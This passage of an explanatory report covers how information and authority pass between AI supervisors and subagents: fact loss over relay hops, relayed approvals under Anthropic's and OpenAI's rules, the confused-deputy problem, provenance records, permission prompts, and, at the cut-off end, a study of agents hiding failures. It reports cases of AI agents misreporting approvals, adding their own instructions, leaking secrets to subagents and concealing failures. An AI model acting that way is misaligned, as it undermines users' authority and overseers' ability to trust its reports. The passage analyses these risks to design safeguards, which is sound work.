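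Sending everything doesn't guarantee the receiver will understand it. Chu and Shen gave the larger Qwen model a complete manual of 1,024 entries in compact form, and it answered 22 of 25 questions correctly, then all 25 when they allowed it eight times as much reasoning. An advisor that receives an entire transcript could similarly miss the subagent's real problem even though the transcript contains it.

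### Four ways to handle "I need admin access"

Suppose the subagent ignores its reporting instructions and sends only "I need admin access." What it really needs is one value from the locked configuration file, the address of the payment company's test server. The supervisor can quote the request, paraphrase it, infer the need behind it, or replace it with its own judgement. Each choice leaves the user with a different decision:

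| What the supervisor does | What the user might read | What the user can decide |
|---|---|---|
| Quotes the request | The subagent repairing the payment test reports: "I need admin access." | Whether to grant admin access, or ask why the subagent wants it |
| Paraphrases it | The subagent needs higher permissions to finish the repair. | Whether to grant permissions that the message doesn't specify |
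| Infers the need | The subagent seems to need only the test server's address. Can you send it? | Whether to send one address |
| Replaces it with its own judgement | The payment test now passes. | Nothing about the request, which the user never sees |

Quoting a subagent's request preserves the evidence but also repeats the subagent's mistake. A busy user may grant admin access because it is the only option in the message, which gives the subagent far more power than the job requires. The user could ask what the access is for, but the supervisor is usually better placed to find out before passing the request on.

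Paraphrasing is useful when a subagent's report is long or full of jargon, but here it makes the request harder to judge. "Higher permissions" could mean anything from reading one file to controlling the whole system, and the user can't tell whether the subagent or the supervisor chose those words.

If the supervisor infers the need correctly, the user gets the smallest and safest decision. But the supervisor could easily be wrong, since the subagent may also need to change the file, or the address may have nothing to do with the failure. The supervisor can check the error log or ask the subagent, "Which file do you need, and which value in it?" As in Chu and Shen's lookup task, a short question could save a lot of guessing.

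Replacing the request with an instruction to use a dummy address works well if the test never contacts the payment company's server. But if the test needs the test server's real address, the dummy could hide the fault, and a user told only that the test passes would have no reason to suspect it. The supervisor should at least mention the substitution in its final report.

For a request that does need the user, quoting and inference work well together:

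> The subagent repairing the payment test has stopped and reported, "I need admin access." The error log shows it could not read `settings/payments/gateway.toml`. I think it needs only the test server's address from that file, but I have not confirmed this. You could send me the address, let the subagent read that one file, or tell me to try a dummy address.

The user can now compare the supervisor's interpretation with the original words and the error. The message also separates what the supervisor knows from what it suspects. The supervisor may not need to send the message if the user has authorised it to grant read access to such files.

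Products differ in how much of this process they show. According to Anthropic's *Escalate hard decisions with the advisor tool*, Claude Code displays a line when the main model consults its advisor, and the user can open the advice if it is readable. If the advice conflicts with what the main model finds in the files, Claude Code is meant to raise the conflict rather than follow the advice. When developers call the advisor from their own programs, Anthropic encrypts some advisors' answers, which the main model can read but the developer can't.

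If the supervisor passed every request upward, the user might have to read 50 a day and would probably start approving them without much thought. In Garicano's terms, the user is the expert in the hierarchy whose time is most valuable, and a supervisor that answers routine requests itself leaves the user more time for the few that involve real access or real money. But the supervisor also decides which requests count as routine, and if it judges badly, an important one may never reach the user.

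## What changes when messages pass through several agents

In the payment example, only the supervisor stands between the subagent and the user. Claude Code allows three layers of subagents by default, so a report from the lowest layer can go through three other agents before it reaches the user. A relay is an agent that passes on a message it did not write, and each time it does so is one hop. Losses that look minor at one hop could add up over several.

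### A simple model of loss

Suppose that each hop keeps a share $p$ of a message's content. After $n$ hops, the share that remains is

$$F_n = p^n$$

If each hop keeps 90 percent of a message's content, 73 percent remains after three hops and 53 percent after six. If each hop keeps 80 percent, only 26 percent remains after six.

The economist Oliver Williamson made a similar argument about companies in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size* (1967). He argued that each layer of management carries out only part of what the layer above intends. This control loss compounds as a firm adds layers, which limits how large the firm can profitably grow.

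The formula assumes that every hop does the same damage, but in experiments with AI agents, early hops often do much more damage than later ones.

However unevenly the losses fall, processing a message cannot add information about the original that the message lacks. This is the data-processing inequality, a result from information theory. A relay can rephrase, sort or polish what it receives, but if an earlier relay dropped the path of the locked configuration file, a later one that sees only the message can at best guess the path.

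Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi (2026), in *On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning*, apply the same idea to decisions made by a chain of agents. If the last agent has to state a probability for each possible answer, and its penalty is the logarithmic error measure from Chu and Shen's connector task, then the cost of working from a message instead of the full evidence is

$$I(Y; H \mid M)$$

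where $Y$ is the correct answer, $H$ is the full evidence and $M$ is the message. The expression measures how much $H$ would still reveal about $Y$ to someone who had already read $M$. It is zero if the message keeps everything that bears on the decision, so a summary that drops most of a long log can be harmless.

Ao and colleagues also prove that a network of agents cannot beat a single ideal decision maker that has the same evidence. Real models are not ideal, and extra agents can help them use their evidence better, as the group of gpt-oss-120b agents did in Yang and colleagues' tests. But discussion can't supply a fact that never reached the group, so some agent has to look at the source again to get it.

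### Copying a brief six times

Zeng (2026), in *Faithful, Not Corrective*, measured how well relays copy when copying is their only task. A program turned twelve invented facts into a short brief about a software migration, a technical incident or a logistics job. The facts included who owned a task, when it was due and what nobody was allowed to do.

Each relay saw only the previous relay's message and had to write out the complete brief again in the same format. To score a message, a strong model answered twelve questions using only that message, and a program compared its answers with the original facts.

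Zeng ran chains of six hops with a strong relay, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and a weak one, Qwen2.5-1.5B, which is about the size of the MiniCPM model that Gu and Lin used for subagents. There were five message formats. One of them was JSON, a standard way of writing data in labelled fields. The table covers the 50 briefs that both relays handled:

| Format | Strong relay: facts kept after six hops | Weak relay: points lost between the first and sixth hops |
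|---|---|---|
| Prose, with an instruction to include every fact and keep names, numbers and codes exact | 100.0% | 14.5 |
| Free prose | 99.8% | 21.8 |
| JSON with six fixed fields | 99.7% | 4.7 |
| Lines of subject, relation and object | 98.5% | 20.7 |
| Lines with a label and a value | 97.7% | 14.2 |

On the full set of 100 briefs, the strong relay kept at least 97.3 percent of the facts in every format. Most of the losses occurred at the first hop, when the relay converted the prose brief into the new format.

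The weak relay ended with between 61.2 and 81.7 percent of the facts, depending on the format. It had little trouble with the formats, since only 1 percent of its JSON messages were invalid, but facts in its messages were missing or wrong.

In practice, agents that relay messages usually have other work to do, so Zeng had the strong relay decide which part of the brief was most urgent before passing the brief on. Its output grew by 24 to 53 percent, depending on the format, but the share of facts it kept changed by less than two percentage points. A weak relay might handle the extra work less well, but Zeng did not test that.

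The experiment used only one strong and one weak model, so it can't show how capable a relay has to be. The two models also come from different families, and the weak one ran in a compressed form. Subagents in commercial products are probably between the two in capability.

### Where the simple model fails

For the weak relay's JSON messages, $p^n$ overestimates how many facts are lost. The first message kept 80.0 percent of the facts, and the sixth still had about 75.3 percent. If every hop had kept the same share as the first, only 26 percent would have survived all six, since $0.8^6 \approx 0.26$.

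Converting a prose brief into JSON was hard for the small model, but copying JSON into JSON was easy. A formula with separate numbers for these two jobs fits much better:

$$F_n = e\,d^{\,n-1}$$

Here $e$ is the share that survives the first hop and $d$ is the share that survives each later one. For JSON, $e$ is 0.800 and $d$ works out to about 0.988:

$$0.800 \times 0.988^5 \approx 0.753$$

For prose with the precision instruction, $e$ is 0.962 and $d$ is about 0.968. This format loses less than JSON at the start but more at each later hop. If both trends continued, JSON would overtake it at about the tenth hop. Zeng gives a similar estimate of nine to ten hops, and warns that this extrapolates beyond the six hops measured.

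A developer who tested only one hop would rank JSON fourth of the five formats for the weak relay, but JSON ranked second after six hops.

### Accurate copies of a mistake

A relay that copies messages accurately also copies their errors. In another test with the weak relay, Zeng split each chain into two branches after the third hop and changed one fact in one branch, replacing the name of a task's owner with a false one. Both branches then ran for three more hops.

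The false name survived to the end of 83 to 100 percent of the chains, depending on the format. The true name survived in 86 to 100 percent, so the relays passed on the false name almost as reliably as the true one. The error didn't noticeably damage the other eleven facts.

This error was hard to catch because nothing else in the brief indicated who the owner was. A relay might notice a deadline that contradicts another date, but the experiment didn't test that. It does show that clarity and consistency after several hops are poor evidence that a message is true. A false statement that the user has approved something could presumably be passed along just as easily as a false name.

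### When relays choose what matters

A relay that copies a message should keep everything, but one that summarises it has to decide what to drop. The next relay then makes the same decision about what remains.

Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, studied this with a 195-word news article about a city's plan to renovate three libraries. They marked 26 details in it, including names, dates, survey results, quotations and expressions of doubt. They then had Gemini 3 Flash pass the article along 100 chains of 100 transmissions each, with an instruction to share "the important parts" with the next agent.

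On average, 8.8 of the 26 details survived, and the text shrank to about 50 words. Most of the loss came in the first 20 transmissions, after which the number of details settled at about nine. The simple model can't reproduce this fast loss followed by a plateau. If $p$ is chosen to match the result after 100 transmissions, the model predicts about 21 details after 20 instead of about nine, and if $p$ is chosen to match the first 20, it predicts that almost none survive to 100.

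The city's name survived to the end of every chain, but quotations, percentages and expressions of doubt tended to disappear within the first three transmissions. Once a message contains only the details this model tends to keep, it can apparently pass through many more copies of the same model with little further loss.

The early loss of doubt is a problem for agents that report to each other. In the payment example, the supervisor told the user that the subagent probably needed only one address, but that this was unconfirmed. In a chain like this one, agents would be much more likely to pass on the detail about the address than the warning that it was unconfirmed.

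Ghafouri and Ferrara tested confidence separately with ten versions of a text on artificial sweeteners, from very cautious to extremely assertive. The versions' confidence scores, on a scale from 0 to 10, started between 2.4 and 7.2, and after 100 transmissions all were close to 4.4. A user at the end of such a chain could hardly tell a subagent's guess from a claim it had checked.

They also asked the model to rewrite the final library text for a human reader. The rewrite recovered almost none of the lost information, as the data-processing inequality would suggest. In their experiments, human readers found the relayed texts more credible and polished than the originals but remembered fewer facts from them. Users may therefore trust a relayed report more than the original, even when it has lost much of the evidence.

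A hundred transmissions is far more than any current product would use for one report. But the heaviest losses came early, so shorter chains with similar instructions may have much the same problem.

### Summaries of summaries

A relay often has to report on unfinished work. Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, studied this with 56 small text games whose rules the player had to discover. In one, the player saw two dials, two buttons and four lamps, and had to work out the correct settings and order of moves. Each attempt, or "life", earned between 0 and 5 marks. The layout changed from life to life but the rules stayed the same.

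Liu compared two setups. In one, a single agent played eight lives and remembered all of them. In the other, eight agents played one life each in sequence, and each left a note of up to 300 characters for the next. That was enough room to convey the rules, since models that received a 300-character statement of them written by the game's designer averaged at least 4.6 marks.

All six models learned less in a chain of agents passing notes than as a single agent that remembered its earlier lives. After eight agents, the chain did about as well as the single agent had after two and a half to four lives. Between 19 and 48 percent of what a model gained from remembering its earlier lives was lost in the notes.

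To find the cause, Liu ran two more kinds of chain. In one, each new agent received the complete record of the earlier lives. In the other, it received only a 300-character note, but the agent writing the note could consult the complete record first. If $M$ is the average score of the single agent, $F$ the score with full records, $C$ the score with notes written from the record, and $R$ the score with ordinary notes, then

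$$M - R = (M - F) + (F - C) + (C - R)$$

The first part is the cost of switching to a new agent. The second is the cost of squeezing the record into one note, and the third is the added cost of writing each note from the previous note. Liu measured all three for three models, using the ten games in which each model's chain had lost the most:

| Model | New agent | One summary | Repeated summaries | Total loss in marks |
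|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Astra | −0.49 | 0.72 | 1.08 | 1.31 |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | −0.05 | 0.82 | 1.82 | 2.59 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.81 | 2.03 |

Switching agents caused little or no loss, and Astra's new agents did slightly better than the one that had played every life. Most of the loss for the two stronger models came from summarising summaries, but for Terra, the weakest model, a single summary caused at least as much loss as re-summarising it did.

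Choosing the worst games probably exaggerates these numbers. Across all 56 games, GPT-6.1-Sol lost only 0.64 marks, but writing notes from the record still recovered 0.39 marks.

Liu's explanation for the loss is that writers leave out details they can't recognise as important. Suppose the payment test fails only on the last day of each month, and a different subagent looks into each failure. None of them has a reason to mention the date, because each sees only one failure. Once their logs are gone, no later agent can compare the dates. GPT-6.1-Sol lost almost nothing in the games that a single agent could solve within two lives, which supports this explanation.

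The notes also gained content as they were passed on, a change that $p^n$ can't describe. In GPT-6.1-Sol's chains, the average note stated 30 percent of a game's rules correctly after the first life and about 50 percent by the fifth, because each agent added evidence of its own. Unlike Zeng's relays, these agents could also test what they had inherited, but when one note stated a rule wrongly, the next corrected it only 16 percent of the time and repeated it 60 percent of the time.

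### When each agent changes the content

In some chains, each agent transforms the message rather than just passing it on or shortening it. For example, one agent turns a request into a plan, the next makes a choice based on the plan, and a third acts on the choice. A mistake in one agent's reasoning then becomes part of what the next agent receives.

Passing messages through several agents can greatly reduce accuracy. According to Zeng, accuracy in Ao and colleagues' experiments fell from 90.7 to 22.5 percent over five stages, whereas the strong relay in *Faithful, Not Corrective* lost almost nothing over six hops. Zeng says the results differ because the stages in Ao and colleagues' experiments had to transform the content. That is plausible, but no experiment has yet given the same agents the same messages and changed only their task. The figures also measure different things. A final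 decision can be wrong because one vital fact was lost, or because an agent had every fact but reasoned badly.

*When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (Perez, Kovač and colleagues, 2024) compared three tasks in which agents rephrased a text, took inspiration from it, or continued it over 50 steps. Texts with different starting points converged more strongly when the task allowed more freedom. The study used older models and measured properties such as length, difficulty and positivity, so its results provide little evidence about how many facts today's models would preserve.

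Relaying a subagent's report usually involves more than one of these jobs. In the payment example, every relay should copy the file path and the error message exactly, but it can safely summarise the subagent's failed attempts. If a relay infers that the subagent needs one address rather than full admin access, it is transforming the request, and the next reader should be able to see that.

### How much the instructions decide

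Zeng told relays to reissue the complete brief, while Ghafouri and Ferrara asked for the important parts. Unsurprisingly, Zeng's chains kept more. The two experiments also used different models, texts and chain lengths, so comparing them can't show how much the wording of the instructions contributed to the difference.

*The PIMMUR Principles* (2026), a review of 576 simulations of social behaviour, reports a more direct test. It criticises researchers for writing the result they expect into their instructions. One of its examples is an earlier telephone-game experiment that instructed 15 agents to pass on a message "as accurately as possible". When the reviewers repeated the experiment without those words, the messages moved away from the original meaning significantly faster.

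They also told the agents to be as inaccurate as possible. The results didn't differ significantly from those with neutral instructions, but the p-value (0.079) was close to the usual threshold, so a larger test might find a significant difference. This isn't enough evidence to conclude that a relay without instructions is as bad as one told to be inaccurate.

The criticism matters most for research that uses AI agents as stand-ins for people, since people pass on gossip without being told to repeat it accurately. A developer can give relay agents the instruction that works, but high scores from carefully instructed agents don't apply to a product whose agents are only vaguely asked to report back.

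### What reduces the loss

#### Asking for precision

The easiest remedy is to tell each relay to include every fact and copy names, numbers and codes exactly. With this instruction, Zeng's strong relay kept every fact through six hops, using 26 percent fewer tokens per message than with JSON.

The weak relay also did best with this instruction, keeping 96.2 percent of the facts after one hop and 81.7 percent after six. By a second measure, based on matching the original wording, it kept 81.5 percent after six hops, compared with 70.7 percent for free prose. The instruction is worth adding, but the weak relay still lost facts at later hops.

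Instructions help much less when the writer lacks the necessary information. Liu asked agents to revise the inherited note, to keep a ledger of what they had confirmed and ruled out, or to mark which rules they had verified. None of these made much difference, because the writers needed evidence from earlier lives that they didn't have.

When the limit on notes increased from 300 to 1,500 characters, GPT-6.1-Sol's average score in its ten worst games rose from 1.65 to 3.83, probably because longer notes had room for observations that nobody could explain yet. Doubling the limit to 3,000 characters brought no further gain.

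#### Giving each fact a fixed place

The JSON messages in Zeng's experiment always had the same six fields: title, people, quantities, constraints, dependencies and prohibitions. When the weak relay used JSON, 94 percent of the facts that were correct in the first message were still correct in the sixth. For the other formats, the figure was between 74 and 85 percent.

Structure alone doesn't explain the result, because the lines with labels and values were also structured and lost about as much after the first hop as prose with the precision instruction. Zeng suggests that fixed fields help because every fact has a stable place, though the small model may simply have seen a lot of JSON in training.

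For the few layers in current products, a precision instruction looks like the better choice, since JSON would outperform it only after about ten hops. Zeng proposes combining a strong model that writes the first structured message with weaker relays that only copy it. Nobody has tested this, but it would suit instructions that travel down from a strong supervisor. It would be less useful for requests that travel up, because the weak subagent writes the first message and may lose facts before any stronger agent sees them.

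Neither remedy corrects errors. The false name survived in 97 percent of the JSON chains and in all of the chains with the precision instruction.

#### Going back to the original record

Returning to the source can restore lost facts and expose false claims. In each model's ten worst games in Liu's study, letting the writer read the full record recovered 82 percent of the loss for GPT-6-Astra and 70 percent for GPT-6.1-Sol, without making the notes longer. In the games where Liu graded the notes, GPT-6.1-Sol's late notes stated 47 percent of the rules correctly when the writer had the record and 24 percent when it didn't.

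Ao and colleagues found a similar benefit in a small test of reviewers. A planner used short reports from other agents to assign providers to eight sets of service appointments, and got five sets right. A reviewer that saw only the same reports also got five right. A reviewer that could open the original records got all eight right, after reading an average of 2.25 records per case. Ao and colleagues calculated that the planner and the first reviewer had already made the best decisions the reports allowed.

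If later agents can return to the source, relays should favour facts that would be hard to find again. Ao and colleagues show why with an example in which a report has room for ten yes-or-no answers. It can state which of ten regular resources are available, or which of 1,024 possible places holds a single backup. If most requests are for regular resources, the first report answers more requests immediately, but finding the backup can then take up to 1,023 checks, one place at a time. With the second report, no request needs more than one check.

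In the payment example, the message should include the path of the locked file and the exact error, because finding them again could take a long search. Including the test's current result matters less, since anyone can rerun the test.

No one can go back to the record unless someone keeps it. Liu recommends storing the raw record outside the agents' contexts and giving it to whoever writes the next summary. Subagents in Anthropic's system share a filesystem with their supervisor, so they could save their logs there and put the location in their reports.

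The agent reading a long record also has to be capable enough to use it. GPT-5.6-Terra recovered only 40 percent of its loss this way, about half as much as Astra. In a chain of mixed models, the strongest agent should probably read the original log instead of relying on a weaker agent's account of it.

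## Who can authorise an action when a request is relayed

Suppose the supervisor in the payment example receives a new message from its subagent: "The user has approved admin access." The supervisor can't tell from the wording whether this is true, because a relay can pass on a false claim as faithfully as a true one.

Whether an action is authorised doesn't depend on how capable the agents relaying the message are. A lawyer may know far more about property than her client, but she can't sell the client's house without the client's agreement, which the client can give in a badly spelled note. Similarly, a strong supervisor can't create an approval by forwarding a request for one. If the user does approve, the approval is valid even if the weakest subagent delivers it. A capable agent may be better at guessing whether the user would approve, but the user still has the right to decide otherwise.

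### Anthropic's rules for Claude

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, and Anthropic uses it in training them. Claude should give weight to its principals' instructions and act on their behalf. Its principals are Anthropic, operators (the companies and individuals who build products on Claude) and users. Claude should generally trust them in that order, but users are entitled to some things that operators can't override.

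Whether someone is an operator or a user depends on their role in the conversation, not on what kind of entity they are, so an AI agent can be either. When Claude supervises subagents that also run on Claude, it acts as an operator, a user or both towards each of them.

A subagent can't instruct its supervisor in the same way. Its output returns to the supervisor as a "conversational input", the same category as a search result or a shared document, and Claude should treat any instructions in such an input as information, not as commands. In the payment example, the supervisor's "Edit only files in `src/payments/`" is an instruction to the subagent, but the supervisor should treat the subagent's "Give me admin access" only as information about what the subagent wants. The supervisor may decide to help, but it must base that decision on what its own principals want.

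A supervisor's authority over its subagents also has limits. Claude should treat an operator like a "relatively (but not unconditionally) trusted manager or employer", and give the operator less benefit of the doubt the more harmful its instructions could be. A subagent could follow an unexplained order to leave a folder alone, but should refuse an order to do serious damage.

If the supervisor acts as the subagent's user, a subagent might conclude that "go ahead" from the supervisor carries the same authority as "go ahead" from the person who started the job. Claude Code rules this out for permission prompts. Askell and colleagues set a similar limit for operators, who can give users no more trust than they have themselves. If the same limit applies to supervisors, a supervisor cannot pass on an approval it never received.

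Claude should be suspicious of messages that claim more authority than their sender has shown. If text in a user's message claims to come from the operator, Claude should normally give it only the trust due to a user. It can be less wary when the text asks for more caution, because it would follow that request from a user anyway. The same distinction makes sense for relayed messages. A subagent told that the user wants it to stop usually risks little by believing the message, but it needs proof before acting on a message that the user has allowed it to use the live payment system.

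Askell and colleagues acknowledged that roles can be ambiguous in systems with several agents and expected to provide more detailed guidance later. Anthropic's online version of the constitution in June 2026 contained the same passage on supervisors and subagents.

### OpenAI's chain of command

OpenAI (2025) ranks instructions by source in the Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave. In the October 2025 edition, the highest level, "root", consists of fixed rules that nobody can override in a conversation. OpenAI's system instructions come next, followed by the developer's instructions and then the user's. The lowest level with any authority is guidelines, which are defaults that the context can override.

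Tool outputs, quoted text and the model's own earlier messages have no authority by default. So if a subagent's report reaches its supervisor as a tool output, the supervisor should treat any instructions in it as information, much as Claude should.

However, someone with authority can delegate some of it to a source that has none. In one of OpenAI's examples, a shop's developer quotes a customer's preferences and tells the model to use them only for style. The customer wants the model to end each reply with a thank-you and to grant any request for a shipping discount. The model should add the thank-you but refuse free shipping. Similarly, a user could let a subagent choose which tests to run but not its own permissions.

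OpenAI deals with subagents mainly through a "scope of autonomy", an agreement between the model and the user about which sub-goals the model may pursue, which side effects are acceptable, and when it has to stop and ask. The scope for a business trip to London might include a budget of $4,000 and a deadline of 24 hours. OpenAI recommends recording the scope in a structured form, with fields such as the permitted tools, the maximum cost and the latest time, so that software can enforce it and people can audit it later.

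OpenAI requires a model that delegates work to ensure that its subagents, and any subagents they start, "operate under the same scope and respect any subsequent changes, including stop-work requests". It also classes starting a subagent as a high-risk activity, which the model may do only if its instructions explicitly authorise it. If the job needs a wider scope, the approval has to come from "the original user or developer", so an intermediate agent can pass on a request for more access but can't grant it.

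OpenAI published a new edition of its Model Spec on October 29, 2026. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz compares it with the previous text and considers the chain of command "fundamentally unchanged". The principle of controlling side effects has moved from the root level to the user level, so a user can now explicitly override it. The new edition also gives clearer guidance on authorisation, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026).

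Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* reports that the model still may not exceed the agreed limits, even when that would benefit the user. It also may not treat its prediction of what the user wants as the user's decision. The rule about predictions is useful for supervisors too, since a strong supervisor may often predict the user's answer correctly.

The two companies' rules have a lot in common:

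| | Claude's constitution, 2026 | Model Spec, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| The supervisor's position | Acts as operator, user or both towards its subagents | Has to keep its subagents within the agreed scope |
| Instructions in a subagent's output | Information, not commands | No authority by default if they arrive as tool output |
| Passing on authority | An operator can't give users more trust than it has | Only the original user or developer can widen the scope |

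Anthropic's version is more helpful to a subagent deciding how to treat its supervisor, while OpenAI's is more helpful to a supervisor deciding what limits to pass on. Software can check a spending limit or a list of tools more easily than it can check whether a model used good judgement. But a written scope can easily miss something: if the user forgot to mention the locked configuration file, the record may not show whether the supervisor is allowed to share its contents.

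Message labels don't completely solve the problem either. In OpenAI's system, the application sets each message's label, so a model can't promote its own message to the user's level just by claiming to be the user. But developers can use the "user" label as a catch-all for data they want to give the model. If an application delivers a supervisor's instructions to a subagent under that label, the label alone won't show whether a person wrote them.

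Both companies also warn that their models don't always behave as intended, so a written rule shouldn't be the only safeguard on a supervisor with access to live payments.

### The confused deputy

In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Norm Hardy described what can go wrong when a program with many permissions works for someone with few. His example came from a company that rented out computer time. Customers used its compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can run. The compiler had permission to write to the folder where it kept usage statistics, which also held the company's billing records.

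Customers could also name a file where the compiler would save debugging information. One customer named the billing file, and the compiler overwrote the company's billing records. The customer had no permission to change that file, but the system checked only the compiler's permissions.

The compiler was a deputy for two parties. It wrote the statistics on the company's behalf and the debugging information on the customer's, but it had no way to specify whose authority it was using for a particular file. Hardy's remedy was to make the permission part of the request. The customer would have to hand over permission to write to the output file along with its name. The customer had no such permission for the billing file, so the attempt would have failed. (Computer scientists call a transferable permission of this kind a "capability", which has nothing to do with how able an agent is.)

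A well-meaning supervisor can make the same mistake as the compiler. Suppose the system refuses to let the payment subagent open `settings/payments/gateway.toml`, but the supervisor's credentials work. The subagent asks for the file. The supervisor sees that the repair depends on it, opens it and pastes everything into its reply, including the password for the live payment service. The system records that an authorised agent read a file, but the subagent now has a password that the system was meant to keep from it.

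Nobody in this example has to mean harm. The supervisor believes it is solving a technical problem, and the subagent may be too weak to realise how much it has asked for. A subagent can also pass on malicious text from elsewhere, which the supervisor may mistake for an ordinary request.

A more capable supervisor might be more likely to notice the password, but it is also better at working out what the subagent wants and finding a way to provide it, so extra capability could make the problem worse. Dong and colleagues found that more capable teams also carried out more harmful requests, which gives some reason to worry, although those requests came from a user, not a subagent.

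Unlike Hardy's compiler, a supervisor can stop and ask. Before using its own access to fulfil a subagent's request, it should check whether the subagent's permissions would have allowed the same action. If not, the supervisor needs a reason to believe that the user wants its access used for this purpose. If the user has told it to "share whatever non-secret settings the repair needs", it has such a reason to share the test server's address, but not the password.

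### Why delegated permission can only shrink

The remedy can also be written as a general rule: an agent can pass on only permissions that it has. Let $U$ be the set of actions that the user is entitled to permit. Let $G_1$ be the actions that the user permits the supervisor, $G_2$ the actions that the supervisor permits the subagent, and so on down the chain. The $n$th agent may then do only what is in all of these sets:

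$$E_n = U \cap G_1 \cap G_2 \cap \dots \cap G_n$$

The symbol $\cap$ means the intersection of two sets, which contains only what they have in common. Each new set can remove actions from the result but never add any, so

$$E_{n+1} \subseteq E_n$$

An agent further down the chain may have the same permissions as the one above it, or fewer, but never more.

For the payment test, suppose that both the user and the supervisor have been a little careless:

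| Action | Can the user permit it? ($U$) | Has the user permitted the supervisor? ($G_1$) | Has the supervisor permitted the subagent? ($G_2$) | May the subagent do it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run the tests | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Edit the payment code | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Edit the tests | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Read the gateway file | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Change live payment accounts | No | Yes | Yes | No |

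The subagent is left with

$$E_2 = \{\text{run the tests},\ \text{edit the payment code}\}$$

The supervisor has told the subagent that it may read the gateway file, but this has no effect because the user never gave the supervisor that permission. The user has told the supervisor that it may change live payment accounts, but only somebody else in the company, perhaps the finance department, can authorise that.

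If the user now permits the supervisor to read the gateway file, the action joins $G_1$. It is already in $U$ and $G_2$, so the subagent may read the file too. Rewording the supervisor's instructions could not have given the subagent this permission. The supervisor can help most by relaying the request to the user and returning the answer.

The formula also shows how to avoid the confused deputy problem. When the supervisor acts on the subagent's behalf, the system should check the action against the subagent's permissions, $E_2$, rather than the supervisor's own longer list.

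#### Where the rule needs help

The formula covers only permission passed down a single chain, but a developer can also give a subagent access directly. For example, the researcher has a GitHub connection that its supervisor lacks. Applying the formula strictly would forbid the researcher from using GitHub on its supervisor's behalf, which would make the arrangement pointless.

The developer therefore has to specify what the researcher may do for the supervisor, for example that it may read code but not delete it. Without such a limit, the researcher could itself become a confused deputy, using its GitHub access to do something the supervisor has no right to order. A weak subagent with powerful access may be especially poor at noticing that an order exceeds the supervisor's authority.

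The rule has to cover information as well as actions. If the supervisor pastes the contents of the gateway file into a message to the payment subagent, the subagent can read them without opening the file, and a system that checks only who opens files won't detect this. Permission to share the file's contents with subagents therefore has to be separate from permission to read the file.

The formula describes what agents should be allowed to do, which may be less than what they can do. If the subagent shares its supervisor's credentials, leaving an action out of $G_2$ doesn't by itself prevent the subagent from taking it. To enforce the limit, the developer has to provide separate credentials or software that checks each action.

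Permissions can also be too narrow. OpenAI warns that users who have to confirm trivial actions could get into the habit of confirming everything.

### Records of who approved what

A user's approval still has to reach the agent that needs it, and an agent's account of the approval isn't enough. This is where provenance comes in: a record of who first issued a message and how it travelled. For permission to read the gateway file, an invented record might look like this:

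> Approved by: the user, in a prompt shown by the software
>
> Action: read `settings/payments/gateway.toml` once
>
> Requested by: the payment repair subagent
>
> Passed on by: the supervisor
>
> Valid until: the end of this job

The software should write this record and keep it where the agents can't edit it. If an agent writes the record, it could enter "approved by the user" when it has misunderstood the user or made the approval up. An agent's own notes need the same caution. Tom's Hardware's *Unreleased OpenAI Astra model added terrifying rogue additional instructions to its remit* reports that during testing one of OpenAI's models added its own instructions to a summary of its unfinished work.

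The record also has to identify the action precisely. An entry such as "The user approved the repair" could cover almost anything. In the example, the approval lets the subagent read one file once. If the subagent tries to edit the file, read it again the next day or read another file, the software should block the attempt and ask the user again.

In *What Your AI Approval Button Hides*, Bartak (2026) proposes that before an agent sends a message on a user's behalf, the user should see the exact reply, its recipient, its consequences, the evidence for sending it and any important missing facts. If the recipient changes after the user approves the message, the approval should no longer count. Bartak suggests testing this by trying to use an out-of-date approval and checking that it fails, but doesn't report having run the test.

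Some actions are hard to specify exactly in an approval. A user might approve the command `python repair.py` without knowing what the file contains, and an agent could then change the file and run the same command. To make the approval exact, the software would have to check the file's contents as well as the command, and the user would need some way to understand those contents.

#### Permission prompts in Claude Code

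Claude Code already has part of such a system. The software shows a background subagent's permission prompt directly to the user, so no agent has to relay the user's answer and none can misreport it.

This arrangement shows who answered the prompt, but not whether they thought about it. *Approval is not oversight* (2026), by the software company Unless, discusses Anthropic figures showing that users approve 97 percent of permission prompts. That rate isn't alarming by itself, because most requests may be harmless. But human review caught only 13.6 percent of dangerous commands, while an automated check caught 89 percent.

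Anthropic reported these figures when it made automatic mode the default in Claude Code. If the results hold up in ordinary use, the change should stop many more dangerous commands. It also means that the user authorises software to decide which actions are safe enough, instead of approving each one. A harmless command could pass that check even though the user didn't want it.

The company Unless argues for setting limits in advance, having the system enforce them and recording what happened. It sells software to businesses, so it has an interest in the question, but its advice fits OpenAI's idea of an agreed scope and leaves the user with fewer prompts to read. In the payment example, the user could let the agents run tests and edit the payment code without asking, but still require exact, one-time approvals for the gateway file and anything that touches real money.

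If the subagent then reports that the user has approved admin access, the supervisor should look for a record of the approval. If there isn't one, the supervisor should tell the user what the subagent claims and which file it needs. The user might then let it read that file once, which is much less access than it asked for.

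## How a stronger agent checks and corrects weaker ones

A stronger agent should treat a subagent's report that "the payment test passes" as cautiously as its report that the user has approved something. The subagent may have fixed the code, run the wrong test, or run nothing.

The supervisor can trust the subagent's report, or it can check the work by opening the changed files and running the test. It then accepts the work, sends it back with corrections, gives the job to another agent, or stops the job. If it has misjudged what the subagent did, it will probably choose the wrong response.

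### How often agents hide their failures

Employees sometimes hide bad news from their bosses, which management researchers call deception in upward communication. In *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) looked for the same behaviour in AI agents. They gave 11 models 200 ordinary-looking tasks in fields such as medicine, law and economics, and made something go wrong in each task. The instructions did not encourage the agents to lie.

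They define upward deception by comparing two judgements of the same job:

$$\Phi(R_f, g) > \Phi(\tau, g)$$

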